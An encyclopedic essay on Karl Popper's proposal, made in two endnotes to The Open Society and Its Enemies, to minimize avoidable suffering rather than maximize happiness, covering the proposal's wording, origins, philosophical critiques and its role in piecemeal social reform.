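# Karl Popper's notes on minimizing suffering in The Open Society and Its Enemies

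## The book, the two notes and their wording

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was a philosopher from Vienna, best known for the view that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. His main political work is *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a two-volume defence of liberal democracy. In two endnotes to the first volume, Popper proposed that public policy should aim to minimize avoidable suffering rather than maximize happiness, because he held that suffering and happiness are not morally symmetrical. Together the two passages would fill about one printed page.

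Popper directed the proposal against utilitarianism, the view that the right act or policy is the one that produces the greatest total happiness after subtracting suffering. On this view, a measure that brings ten units of happiness to some people and four units of suffering to others scores six, and is better than any alternative with a lower score. In 1725, Francis Hutcheson wrote of the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers. Jeremy Bentham turned this "greatest happiness principle" into a test for laws, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick later defended versions of it.

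### A war book from New Zealand

Popper came from a family of Jewish origin that had converted to Lutheranism. He was teaching in a Vienna school when he published his first book, *Logik der Forschung*, in 1934, and he had expected for some years that Hitler would take Austria. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest* (1974), he says that at the end of 1936 he was offered academic hospitality at Cambridge, meant for a refugee, and an ordinary lectureship at Canterbury University College in Christchurch, New Zealand. He took the lectureship and asked Cambridge to invite another Viennese philosopher in his place.

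Popper made the final decision to write *The Open Society* in March 1938, on the day he heard that German troops had entered Austria, and he finished it in February 1943. He called it and its companion, *The Poverty of Historicism*, his "war effort". The longer book grew out of the shorter one by accident, after friends in Christchurch were puzzled by a section of *The Poverty* and by some remarks on the totalitarian side of Plato's *Republic*. Popper's attempt to explain himself filled two volumes. *Karl Popper and Social Democracy* (Saudino, 2022) gives the working title of *The Open Society* as "A Political Philosophy for Everyman".

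Popper wrote the book in poor conditions. Shearmur (1996), in *The Political Thought of Karl Popper*, says the college library held about 15,000 volumes, hardly more than Popper's father had owned in his Vienna apartment. Popper had to buy his own typing paper, and the university told him that time spent on research was stolen from his teaching. He sent the manuscript to American friends, who never submitted it to a publisher. The art historian Ernst Gombrich and the economist Friedrich Hayek eventually placed it with Routledge in London.

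The book attacks what Popper calls historicism, the belief that history follows laws that people can use to prophesy its course. He traces this belief from Plato to Hegel and Marx, and blames it for making educated people ready to accept totalitarian rule as inevitable. He argues instead for an "open society", whose members judge and change their own institutions, and for a method of reform he calls piecemeal social engineering.

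Popper wanted people without philosophical training to be able to read the book, so he moved everything of more specialized interest into notes at the end, as he explains in the preface. In a headnote he adds that one can read the text without them. Fourmilab's *Books by Popper, Karl R* quotes this and urges readers not to skip the notes. In the fourth edition of 1962, the first volume has about two hundred pages of text and well over a hundred of notes. The formula "Minimize suffering" is in the notes, among references to Greek sources.

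### The chapter 5 note

Chapter 5 of the first volume, "Nature and Convention", deals with the origin of moral rules. Popper holds that people make these rules and that no statement of fact entails one. For example, many people suffer from diseases, but that fact does not settle whether to do something about it, obstruct those who try, or do nothing.

Popper denies that one set of norms is as good as another just because norms are man-made. Symphonies and mathematical calculi are man-made too, he replies, and nobody thinks them all equally good. He says the most important of the worlds that man has created is that of "the moral demands, for equality, for freedom, and for helping the weak". The chapter 5 note is attached to the end of that sentence. He then limits the comparison with art, since many moral decisions involve the life and death of other people and decisions in art are much less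 urgent. He adds that it would be misleading to treat a decision about slavery as a matter of taste.

In the note just before the one containing "Minimize suffering", Popper accepts a distinction between propositions, which one asserts, and proposals, which one adopts. "Minimize suffering" is a proposal in this sense. Popper introduces it with "I suggest" and does not claim to have derived it from anything about human nature.

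Popper begins by saying that his position is clear enough from the text, but that he will briefly formulate the most important principles of "humanitarian and equalitarian ethics". He then lists three numbered principles.

The first is tolerance towards all who are not intolerant and do not propagate intolerance. Popper writes that this implies respecting other people's moral decisions as long as they do not conflict with tolerance. He refers to his notes to chapter 7 for the exception. There he argues that the intolerant may destroy tolerance in a society that tolerates everything, which philosophers now call the paradox of tolerance.

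The second principle concerns suffering and opens with the broad claim that "all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering or pain". This is a claim about urgency, and Popper does not write that suffering is the only evil or that happiness is worthless. On this basis, he proposes to replace the utilitarian formula "Aim at the greatest amount of happiness for the ...", or in short "Maximize happiness", with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all", or in short "Minimize suffering".

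These versions are not equivalent. The word "avoidable" limits the long formula to suffering that human action or institutions could prevent, and "for all" replaces "the greatest number" so that no minority is left out. The short formula omits both qualifications. Popper plainly means it as an abbreviation, since he introduces it with "or briefly", but it is the version that later writers have mostly repeated. The abstract of Fricke's *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* (2002), for example, gives only the short pair.

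Popper believes the formula can become "one of the fundamental principles (admittedly not the only one) of public policy". He had earlier announced principles of ethics, however, and he does not explain whether private persons should live by the formula as well. Toby Ord, a critic of the asymmetry, takes the narrower reading in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, where he says Popper was trying to construct three practical principles for public policy. Popper also warns, in a parenthesis, that the principle of maximizing happiness is apt to produce a benevolent dictatorship.

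He states the asymmetry only after this, and explains it as a difference in urgency. Promoting happiness is "in any case much less urgent" than helping those who suffer and trying to prevent suffering. Because the rule includes prevention, it also covers people who are not yet in pain. He adds that the work against suffering has little to do with "matters of taste", whereas promoting happiness has much to do with them. The phrase comes from the page of chapter 5 to which the note belongs, where Popper denies that moral decisions are purely matters of taste. In the note, he concedes that happiness is to a considerable extent a matter of taste.

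The third principle is the fight against tyranny, which Popper rewords as the attempt to safeguard the other principles through legislation, without relying on the benevolence of people in power. It is more a view about how a society can secure tolerance and the relief of suffering than a further moral aim. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) shortened the principles on tolerance and tyranny to "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny".

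Popper does not rank the three principles or say what to do when they conflict. He may have thought that no such guidance was possible. Looking back on the book in *Unended Quest*, he wrote that some clashes of values cannot be resolved, because moral principles may conflict.

### Where the chapter 9 note belongs

Chapter 9 compares two ways of reforming a society. Popper titled the chapter "Aestheticism, Radicalism, Utopianism" in the first edition and later changed "Radicalism" to "Perfectionism". The Utopian engineer begins with a blueprint of the ideal state, while the piecemeal engineer looks for and fights "the greatest and most urgent evils of society" instead of pursuing its greatest ultimate good. The chapter 9 note is attached to the sentence quoted here, on page 158 of the fourth edition.

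Popper also states the asymmetry in the main text. He writes that every generation has a claim on the reformer, though perhaps not so much a claim to be made happy, because no institution can make a man happy, as a claim "not to be made unhappy, where it can be avoided".

Popper ends the second principle in the chapter 5 note with a reference to note 2 of chapter 9, where he refers back to that principle when he describes suffering as an appeal for help. He sets out the rule and its accompanying principles in the chapter 5 note and gives most of his reasons in the chapter 9 note, where he also repeats the long formula and asks that people share unavoidable suffering as equally as possible.

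### Variant wordings

According to Walter Kaufmann (1959), a revised one-volume American edition of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* appeared in 1950, after three English impressions. Revised London editions came out in 1952, 1957 and 1962, and a fifth edition in 1966. In his preface to the second London edition, Popper wrote that he had only added new material and corrected mistakes "of matter and style". Some quotations of the chapter 9 note in later literature differ from the 1962 text.

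| Subject | Wording given for 1952 | Fourth edition, 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| The error of the Utilitarians and Kant | "fundamentally wrong in this point" | "wrong on this point" |
| Whether argument can settle it | "not one for rational argument" | "not completely decidable by rational argument" |
| What suffering does | "makes a direct moral appeal for help" | "makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help" |
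| Why negative demands are better | "It adds to the clarity of ethics" | "It adds to clarity in the field of ethics" |

The first three readings in the middle column come from a quotation in the web essay *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, and the fourth comes from Smart. Most of the differences are stylistic, but the one about rational argument is substantive. In the earlier wording, Popper puts the asymmetry outside argument altogether, which would make it rather hard to understand why he then gives reasons in the note. In the later wording, he allows that reasons can count for or against it, though they may not decide the matter.

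It is unclear which edition first carried the milder sentence. The web quotation is dated 1952, but the reference below it names Princeton University Press and a first volume, while the American edition was a single volume published in 1950. The words could therefore come from the American text of 1950 or the London text of 1952. Smart's quotation is better sourced, since he cites the second edition by volume, chapter and note. He does not quote the sentence about rational argument, but unless he miscopied, the note's wording in 1952 differed from its wording in 1962. The simplest explanation is that Popper revised it for the third or fourth edition.

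There is a small reason to favour the fourth edition, though it supports only a guess. Popper credited most of that edition's improvements to W. W. Bartley and Bryan Magee, and Bartley was then working on how far a rationalist can defend his own basic commitments by argument. Ord's quotation of the sentence on the pleasure-pain scale also lacks the words "in principle", which may be another edition's wording or a slip.

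None of this affects the rule. The long formula that Smart quotes from the chapter 5 note in the 1952 edition matches the 1962 text word for word.

### Where Popper got the idea

Popper names no source for the rule and cites no page of Bentham, Mill or Sidgwick in either note. He did date other ideas in a 1967 letter, which Shearmur prints, tracing parts of *The Poverty of Historicism* to 1919 or 1920 and his views on piecemeal engineering to about 1922. The chapter of *Unended Quest* on the writing of *The Open Society* contains no similar remark about suffering.

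In his autobiography, Popper recalls compassion as one of the strongest emotions of his childhood and says the poverty of Vienna was "almost always at the back of my mind". He also grew up around utilitarian liberalism. His father, a lawyer and a liberal of Mill's school, owned Mill's collected works in German translation and sat on committees that ran homes for orphans and the homeless. Boyer (2023), in *Love, Compassion and Reason in The Open Society and Its Enemies*, interprets compassion as the emotion that, in Popper's philosophy, sets off our moral decisions.

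In 1919 the Vienna police shot several young workers during a demonstration that communists had instigated. Popper, who had regarded himself as a communist for two or three months, felt that he shared the responsibility. Marxist theory excused such deaths on the ground that capitalism claims more victims than the revolution will. He began to ask whether any science could support such a calculation, and he wrote that the experience left him with "a life-long revulsion of feeling". But the calculation was itself an attempt to minimize total suffering. If the rule originated in 1919, it must have come from his horror at the deaths rather than from the Marxist calculation.

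The idea has earlier precedents. A few pages after the sentence that carries the chapter 5 note, Popper quotes the Greek Sophist Antiphon, who complained of conduct that brings "more suffering where there should be less" as well as "less pleasure where there could be more". The use of "should" for suffering and "could" for pleasure may hint at an asymmetry between them, but Popper does not comment on it. The web essay *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* identifies the Victorian writer Edmund Gurney as a forerunner, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* objects to tracing the idea mainly to Popper. Such precedents do not show what Popper had read. Malachi Hacohen's 2000 biography, which *Hacohen on Popper* (2017) calls the first comprehensive book on Popper's life and work, follows his intellectual development to 1945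 and is the natural place to look for evidence of his reading.

The candidate closest to Popper's own family is Josef Popper-Lynkeus, an inventor and social reformer from the Bohemian town of Kolin who was very famous in the early twentieth century, according to the encyclopedia article *Popper-Lynkeus, Josef (1838–1921)*. He wanted the state to guarantee everyone the necessities of life and to leave luxuries to a free market, a division of labour similar to Popper's between relieving misery and promoting happiness. Popper's father owned his books, and Popper thought him "apparently a distant relative". But *Unended Quest* presents him as a family connection and as a "half-socialist" with a following among the Viennese admirers of the physicist Ernst Mach, and Popper does not link him with the rule about suffering.

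## Why Popper held that suffering and happiness are not symmetrical

Popper gives his reasons for this view in the chapter 9 note. He begins with the belief that there is "no symmetry between suffering and happiness, or between pain and pleasure". He says that the greatest happiness principle and Kant's principle, which he quotes as "Promote other people's happiness", are both wrong on this point.

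Kant held in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that people have a duty to pursue two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. He left out one's own happiness because everyone already wants it. Unlike utilitarians, Kant does not add up happiness across people, and he lets each person judge how much to do and for whom. But his formula, like Bentham's, makes happiness the thing to promote, so cheering up a contented neighbour falls under the same duty as feeding a hungry one. Popper objects to that. His objection fits Kant's formula better than Kant's explanation of it, which defines beneficence as promoting the happiness of others in need. Popper may have seen this, since he calls the two principles wrong "at least in their formulations".

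### Four claims in three sentences

The argument itself takes Popper three sentences, and they contain four claims:

- The appeal claim: suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while nothing comparable calls on us to make a man happier if he is "doing well anyway".
- The scale claim: utilitarians wrongly assume a continuous scale on which degrees of pain are negative degrees of pleasure.
- The outweighing claim: from the moral point of view, pleasure cannot outweigh pain.
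- The between-persons claim: least of all can one man's pleasure outweigh another man's pain.

The outweighing claim entails the between-persons claim, because if no pleasure can outweigh a pain, nobody else's pleasure can. The reverse does not hold, because one could think that pleasure can make up for pain within one life but never between people. Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering*, cites the psychologist Richard Ryder and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad for this view. The appeal claim is independent of both, since a large enough benefit may still outweigh an urgent call for help.

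Popper rejects a single scale for pleasure and pain on moral grounds. He describes the scale and then objects that, "from the moral point of view", pleasure cannot outweigh pain. He leaves open whether a psychologist could measure both feelings on one scale. Rejecting the scale does not refute utilitarianism. *The Quantification of 'Happiness'*, a thesis from McMaster University, denies that pleasure and pain fit one metrical scale but keeps a utilitarianism with two separate parts, one for pleasure and one for suffering.

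Popper's word "especially" in the last claim is odd. If pleasure could never outweigh pain, that would be just as true within one person's life as between two people. Either Popper thought the case of two people was more obvious, or he did not mean the general claim to hold without exception.

### A festival and a dancer

Suppose a town council can hold a festival that gives 100 people 10 units of pleasure each and causes one neighbour 50 units of pain. A utilitarian subtracts 50 from 1,000, gets 950 and approves. It would take 20 such neighbours to bring the total to zero. Someone who counts each unit of pain *w* times would also approve as long as *w* is less than 20, because the total would be 1,000 − 50*w*.

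The same person could feel both the pain and the pleasure. For example, a dancer might endure 50 units of pain in training and then enjoy 10 units of pleasure on each of 100 evenings.

| View | The festival | The dancer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Approve (+950) | Approve (+950) |
| Appeal claim | The neighbour has the stronger call, but no verdict follows | No call for help, if she chose the pain |
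| Scale claim | No sum exists | No sum exists |
| Outweighing claim | Reject | Reject |
| Between-persons claim | Reject | Does not apply |

The appeal claim would decide a slightly different case, in which the council could pay either for the festival or for treating a pain of 50 units that the neighbour already had. If the hundred were doing well, Popper would have the council pay for the treatment. In the case in the table, only the last two claims rule out the festival, and they would also rule it out if a million people enjoyed it and the neighbour suffered one unit.

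### The appeal for help

Popper's comparison is flawed because the sufferer is both in pain and worse off than the man who is doing well, and being worse off may by itself explain why his need has the stronger moral appeal. This explanation fits prioritarianism, which *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (Mathison, 2018) defines as the view that our obligation to help someone is stronger the worse off that person is. If we can give 10 units of well-being to either a person at −50 or a person at +50, a prioritarian helps the first. But a prioritarian would also choose a person at +10 over a person at +90, although neither suffers, so this reasoning does not depend on suffering.

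The best-known argument for the asymmetry since Popper has the same flaw. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld, quoted in *Suffering and happiness* (Vinding, 2020), imagines a drug that gives people a joy as intense as the agony that anaesthesia spares surgical patients. Mayerfeld thinks providing the drug would clearly matter less than providing anaesthesia. Most people would agree, but that may be because a patient having surgery without anaesthetic is far worse off than one who merely misses some joy.

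One can tell the two views apart only by looking near zero. A prioritarian's weights change gradually, so relieving a mild itch is only slightly more important than providing a mild amusement. Popper's view has a break at zero, because only the itch calls for help. Most people would probably feel little difference between the two cases, which favours the prioritarian. Popper's view is more plausible higher up the scale, where the person at +10 could be happier but is not in any trouble, so it seems strange to call the matter urgent. Vinding defends the asymmetry on this ground, arguing that a neutral state that could have been a happy one is not a problem for anybody.

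A supporter of the asymmetry may still think urgency depends on more than pain. H. B. Acton, whose 1963 paper Mathison quotes, thought it could be more urgent to make a happy man happier than to relieve suffering that someone had brought on himself.

### One scale for pleasure and pain

According to Knutsson (2016), sums like the festival one require a single scale with a zero point and common units, a way of measuring that involves no value judgements, and comparisons that hold between people.

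Rough comparisons are possible. Mathison points out that hospital patients can rate their pain out of ten, that torture is plainly more intense than the pleasure of a jelly bean, and that strong pains and strong pleasures both crowd out other thoughts. This may be enough to judge a policy with totals of 1,000 and 50, but it would not be if the totals were 60 and 50.

Knutsson reports a deeper doubt, raised by James Griffin, that when people judge a pleasure to be as large as a pain, they may only be judging that they would not mind having both. The figures 10 and 50 would then already contain the value judgement they are supposed to inform. A recent exchange shows how this happens. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argued that tiny pleasures of the same intensity as pinpricks must outweigh them, since otherwise they would not have that intensity according to classical utilitarianism. The Center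 for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* answers that this begs the question, and that a negative utilitarian could define intensity to get the opposite result.

If Griffin is right to doubt that there is a common scale, neither Popper nor anyone else can claim that pain matters more than an *equal* amount of pleasure. Ord makes this point in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* against the moderate view that suffering counts for more. He argues that if the units measure moral importance, a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness are equally important by definition. Knutsson replies that the problem is just as bad for people who say the two count equally. Popper's appeal claim and outweighing claim avoid the problem because neither mentions equal amounts.

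Some writers have looked to science for support. Adam Shriver, whom Vinding quotes, concluded from neuroscience that pleasure and pain are two types of experience, not opposite ends of one scale. People may still be able to weigh them against each other, just as a commuter can weigh a higher salary against a longer journey although money and time share no unit.

Philosophers have more recently asked why pain should count for more than pleasure in a person's own life. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, separates that question from whether pain counts for more morally. *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* (2025) proposes that pain counts for more because it is partly self-defeating, in that it drives people to deal with a problem while distracting them from doing so. A utilitarian could accept this and count the distraction as a further harm. A utilitarian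 could also accept Mathison's view that the worst pains are more intense than any possible pleasure, since this would only extend the negative half of the scale.

### Pinpricks and agony

The claim that pleasure never outweighs pain is hard to reconcile with ordinary behaviour. People sprint for the bus to reach the theatre on time, as Ord observes, and they go to the gym. If the claim is true, they are wrong to do so even when nobody else is affected.

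Ord uses an extreme case to challenge the view that no pleasure can outweigh any pain. In a world full of love and joy, someone pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and finds that the scent of the rose more than makes up for it. On this view, it would be right to prevent the prick by reducing everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique* objects that the story is forceful because it involves destroying a happy world that already exists. It proposes instead a choice, made before anyone exists, between a world of perfectly untroubled people and a world of bliss with one pinprick. Choosing the untroubled world then seems less absurd. But the person smelling the rose would still think the prick worth it, and it is hard to see for whose sake anyone should prevent it. The critique answers that the victim is the moment of suffering itself. This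 treats the moments of one life as if they were separate people, and so removes the distinction Popper marks with "especially".

Popper's claim that suffering makes a direct appeal for help gives him a better defence. A runner with aching legs is not asking for help, so a rule about answering appeals need not interfere with him. Popper also allows pain to avoid something worse. In another note to chapter 9, he mentions cutting off a man's limb to save his life and says that most of us do not doubt this is right. Neither point makes his claim that pleasure cannot outweigh pain true as he wrote it.

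A weaker version of the asymmetry holds that pleasure can outweigh a pinprick but not agony. Ord objects by describing a long series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If pleasure can outweigh only the milder pains, then at some point in the series a barely noticeable difference makes a pain infinitely worse. The Center for Reducing Suffering responds that someone can defend such a threshold without using numbers, and so without calling anything infinitely worse.

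Dropping the numbers does not remove the difficulty. If at every step enough of the milder pains would together be worse than the stronger one, then some number of pinpricks would be worse than the agony, and any pleasure that outweighed all those pinpricks would also outweigh the agony. The defender has to say that the condition fails at some step in the series, though it may be unclear which.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, also makes a serious argument on the defender's side, comparing whole lives instead of single pains. The argument starts from two assumptions. The first is that some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of "lousy" lives, which are only just not worth living. The second is that however many good lives we add to a population, adding enough lousy lives along with them makes things worse overall. Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any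 two populations, that the rankings are transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

It follows from the first assumption that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. If one tortured life were at least as good as, say, 1,000 lousy lives, then two would be at least as good as 2,000, and so on for any number of tortured lives, which contradicts the assumption. By the second assumption, adding a billion good lives to a population along with enough lousy lives is a change for the worse. A single tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives, so adding it along with the billion good lives is also a change for the worse. The same reasoning works for any number of good lives, so no number of them can compensate for the tortured one.

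Mogensen does not insist on the conclusion, and a reader who finds it incredible can reject one of the assumptions. The argument partly supports Popper. It makes it defensible to hold that the happiness of others cannot make up for the very worst suffering, but it does not extend this to minor pains such as a pinprick, or to pains that people accept for their own later pleasure.

### One person's pain and another's pleasure

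Popper kept the claim about trade-offs between people. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he wrote that "we should never attempt to balance anybody's misery against somebody else's happiness" (quoted by the Center for Reducing Suffering). The claim is appealing because the dancer in the example gets something back for her pain, while the neighbour gets nothing.

But this may be a point about fairness. Griffin (1979), in *Is unhappiness morally more important than happiness?*, concludes that an appeal to justice handles such cases better than the doctrine that removing unhappiness matters more than promoting happiness. Griffin thinks that when one person suffers and another benefits, it takes a good deal more benefit to justify the suffering. We can test this by changing the festival example so that the neighbour loses 50 units of pleasure but feels no pain. If the objection were only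 about who gains and who loses, it should be just as strong. Most people would probably mind spoiling the neighbour's evening less than hurting him, which suggests that the pain matters as well as the distribution. A prioritarian could again reply that pain leaves him at a lower level of wellbeing.

Vinding's essay discusses one case that supports the asymmetry and one that challenges it. In the first, a crowd in the Colosseum enjoys watching one person's torture, and with enough spectators the utilitarian sum becomes positive. In the second, which comes from two critics of Ryder, everyone in a population is neither suffering nor particularly happy, and a mild, brief pain for one of them would give all the others a blissful life. Ryder would forbid causing that pain. Vinding replies that the critics make the people sound vaguely troubled, and that the case is weaker if we imagine them as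 perfectly content. He is right that it is weaker, but denying everyone else a blissful life to spare one person a mild, brief pain still needs some defense.

The crowd's use of the victim as entertainment also complicates the Colosseum case. Mogensen examines this with Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. He changes the story so that the child is in a distant country and the child's misery no longer produces the city's happiness, but rescuing the child would still destroy that happiness. With this change, he no longer feels that the city's joy is too little to justify leaving the child there. Mayerfeld considers a similar case from William James and says that the change does not alter his intuition.

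The between-persons claim is therefore strongest where someone hurts one person as a means of pleasing others, whereas the noise of a festival is only a side effect. Taken strictly, the claim would forbid every public entertainment that gives a single resident a headache, and it is hard to believe that Popper wanted that. W. D. Ross's version, which Mathison quotes from a 1939 book, is easier to accept. It holds that inflicting pain on one person requires a substantially greater pleasure for someone else, and twenty to one might well be enough.

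### The analogy with science

Popper ends the note by drawing "some kind of analogy" between his view of ethics and the view of science in *Logik der Forschung*. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black one refutes the claim. Scientists therefore cannot establish general theories, and can only propose them and discard those that fail. He thinks our moral demands are clearer when we ask to eliminate suffering rather than promote happiness, just as the task of science is clearer when we describe it as eliminating false theories.

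This is a modest point about how to word a demand. The logic of falsification does not carry over to ethics, because a person's pain does not contradict anything in the way that a black swan contradicts the statement that all swans are white.

Popper's analogy with science may even work against him. Scientists remove errors because they want the truth, as he later said openly. Someone who only wanted to avoid error could propose no theories at all, but Popper always asked for bold ones. If ethics is similar, people should remove suffering for the sake of something positive, presumably happiness, which would then be the real aim.

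Popper could reply that the parallel stops there. A false theory is a failure only because we wanted a true one, whereas a toothache is bad whether or not it displaces any joy. This reply preserves the asymmetry, but the analogy then gives it little support. He could also keep the parallel and say that people would find their own happiness while public policy removed their miseries, just as scientists must invent their own theories and the scientific method only eliminates the false ones. That fits his remark in the chapter 5 note that happiness is largely a matter of taste. But it makes the asymmetry a division of labour between citizens and the state, and leaves open how much happiness matters.

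### What argument can settle

In the 1962 text, Popper says that his disagreement with the utilitarians and Kant is "not completely decidable by rational argument". This follows from his view that norms cannot be derived from facts. No discovery about the brain or count of the people in pain can by itself prove that suffering comes first or that the utilitarians are right.

Popper refers readers to a further note to chapter 9 and to chapter 24. The note discusses the idea that ethics is a matter of taste. Popper agrees if this means only that the rational methods of science cannot solve ethical problems. But he says ethical problems differ from matters of taste because they "concern men, and their lives", whereas anyone who dislikes a novel can leave it unread. In chapter 24, he argues that reasoning cannot force a basic moral decision on anyone but can show what the decision involves. We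 work out the consequences of a principle in concrete cases and see whether our conscience can accept them. Popper compares this to testing a scientific theory, except that the verdict of our conscience depends on us and the result of an experiment does not.

By this standard, the pinprick and the Colosseum are legitimate tests. Mathison complains that Popper says little to justify the asymmetry and seems to find it intuitively obvious. Popper could answer that no basic norm has a proof, but he could still have worked through the consequences of his claim, as chapter 24 recommends. The chapter 9 note does not do this for a single trade of pain for pleasure. If he had considered someone who puts up with the discomfort of running for a bus, he would probably have qualified his claim that pleasure cannot outweigh pain.

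Some disagreements would remain even after that. Mayerfeld and Mogensen have different intuitions about whether the happiness of many people can justify leaving one person in misery when nobody is using that person. On Popper's account, they could disagree without either having made a mistake in reasoning.

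## Minimizing avoidable suffering as a rule for reform

Governments have to act while their citizens still disagree about cases like these. Popper's advice to governments in chapter 9 of *The Open Society* depends on the rule of minimizing avoidable suffering.

### Two kinds of social engineering

Popper borrowed the term "social engineering" from the American jurist Roscoe Pound. He uses it to mean the deliberate design and reform of institutions, and distinguishes Utopian from piecemeal engineering.

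The Utopian engineer argues that acting rationally means choosing an aim and then finding the means to achieve it. A politician should therefore settle the ultimate aim, the ideal state, and then draw up a blueprint before acting. Popper calls this argument "convincing and attractive" and thinks this makes it more dangerous. His main example is Plato's *Republic*, in which the philosophers treat the city as a canvas they must clean before they can paint. They clean it by sending everyone over the age of ten into the country and bringing up the children themselves.

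The piecemeal engineer may have an ideal society in mind, but he does not need one to begin reform. He looks for the worst present evil and changes an institution to deal with it. Popper mentions health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, budgets that counteract depressions, and educational reform. If many families were losing their homes when the main earner fell ill, a piecemeal engineer would introduce sickness insurance, watch what happened to those families and adjust the benefits.

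A reformer can learn by trial and error whether an insurance scheme is working, but not whether he should have started with schools instead. He needs Popper's rule about suffering to decide where to start, because it puts the greatest and most urgent avoidable suffering first.

In a note to chapter 9, Popper says that piecemeal reform can be bold and need not keep to "smallish" problems, and that the complexity we can handle depends on our experience. He thought it would not be very difficult to establish institutions to prevent wars of aggression, though people often call such institutions Utopian.

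In *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in June 1947 and published in 1948, Popper offered a recipe for telling admissible reforms from Utopian blueprints. Reformers should work for "the elimination of concrete evils" by direct means. They should fight poverty by guaranteeing everybody a minimum income, fight disease by building hospitals and medical schools, and fight illiteracy as they fight crime. A revolutionary also wants to end poverty, but expects it to disappear once society has a new economic system. Popper does not say how high the minimum income should be or who should pay for it, but introducing one would still be a large reform, since it would affect wages, taxes and most other benefits.

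### Help as a duty and happiness as a private matter

Popper's first political argument is that institutions can prevent misery but cannot make a man happy. He develops it in chapter 24 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies Volume 2*, where he argues against people who want love to rule instead of reason. Popper (1945) says that to love someone is to wish to make him happy, and he calls making the people happy "perhaps the most dangerous" of all political ideals. He thinks this ideal always leads rulers to impose their own "higher" values on others.

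In a passage that Boyer quotes, Popper says we have a duty to help those who need our help, but it "cannot be our duty ...". He argues that their happiness does not depend on us and that trying to bring it about would often intrude on their privacy. This goes further than the claim about moral appeal in the chapter 9 note, which leaves room for a weaker duty to make others happy.

Popper makes an exception for friends. We may press our taste in music on a friend because he can end the friendship, but a citizen cannot get rid of a ministry so easily. Popper therefore puts pain, suffering and injustice on what Bentham would have called the "agenda" of public policy, and leaves the higher values "very largely" to private life. He titled a paper of about 1946 "Public and Private Values". Bryan Magee later paired "Minimize avoidable suffering" with a second principle, "Maximize the freedom of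 individuals to live as they wish".

The claim about institutions is too strong, since a hospital cannot guarantee that its patients will not be miserable, and a public park gives pleasure to thousands. It is partly right, though. A surgeon can set a broken leg without knowing what the patient wants to do with it, whereas a government that set out to make him happy would have to find out what he wants or decide for him. This is a good reason not to impose happiness on people, but a weak one against building the park, since nobody has to use it.

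### Agreement about evils

Popper also argues that people can agree on evils more easily than on ideals. In chapter 9, he says that those who suffer can judge for themselves, and others can hardly claim that they would like to change places with them, but few people, if any, could judge a plan for a whole society. In the Brussels address he adds that we meet poverty, unemployment and disease every day, or meet people who can describe them to us, while we know ideal goods only from our dreams and those of poets and prophets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes another essay in which he calls new ways of happiness "theoretical, unreal things".

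Popper thinks people can agree more easily about existing suffering than about the ideal society. One person may want a society of pious farmers and another a society of artists, and no experiment will show which of them is right, but both can see that their neighbour has no work. This agreement matters to Popper because reformers who can persuade people do not need to force them.

This is probably the best of his political arguments, and even Smart, who attacked negative utilitarianism, conceded that people agree more readily on evils. But a reform also requires agreement on what to do about an evil. Two people who both deplore unemployment may disagree about its cause, so one wants to cut wages and the other wants the government to spend more.

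People may also rank evils differently. Popper's test of changing places does not help much here, because nobody wants to change places with either an unemployed miner or a patient waiting for an operation, and that does not tell a government which of them to help first. The government could ask people which of the two they would rather be, but their answers would differ. People also disagree about whether some things are evils at all. Many consider gambling a misery that the state should prevent, while many others consider it a harmless pleasure, so deciding what counts as an evil again involves matters of taste.

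Popper knew that comparing evils is hard. In note 6 to chapter 9, he discusses Marxists who weigh the suffering of a revolution against the suffering under capitalism, and he objects that we are "not really able to assess the evils in question". A minister who compares unemployment with disease faces a milder form of the same problem. Popper's argument survives if we take it to claim only that existing evils are easier to judge than an ideal state. People disagree about evils too, but they can question the unemployed and the sick, whereas an ideal state has no inhabitants to question.

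### Mistakes, complaints and dictators

Popper says that if a reform of one institution goes wrong, the damage is not very great and readjustment is not very difficult. The mistake is also easier to find. If a country changes only its unemployment benefit and more families then fall into debt, officials have a good idea where to look, but they would not if the country had changed its currency, schools and land ownership in the same year. Popper compares the reformer to a manufacturer, who would not put a new engine into production from a blueprint without first building and adjusting a model.

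In *The Open Society as an Enemy* (2024), the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander gives examples of what can happen otherwise. Soviet funeral directors had to supply the 1,000 coffins in the plan even if only 800 people died. Officials judged the plan's success by the quantity of raw materials factories used, so sofas got bigger and chandeliers heavier, until Khrushchev complained about it in 1957.

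A government can correct its mistakes only if it hears about them, and this is the main point of Popper's argument about dictatorship. He gives no reasons in the chapter 5 note for his warning about a benevolent dictatorship, but he supplies them in later chapters:

1. People have different ideas of a happy society, and no scientific method can choose between them.
2. A government that wants to build one therefore has to pick an ideal and overrule everyone who prefers another.
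3. The work takes a long time and inconveniences many people, so the government must ignore or silence complaints, including reasonable ones.
4. Without complaints, even a well-meaning dictator cannot find out whether his measures are doing any good.

Popper credits Tocqueville with the last point. He adds that the dictator's successors may want a different ideal, in which case people will have suffered for nothing. In the Brussels address he says the planners must therefore stamp out competing ideals and, as far as possible, "all memory of them".

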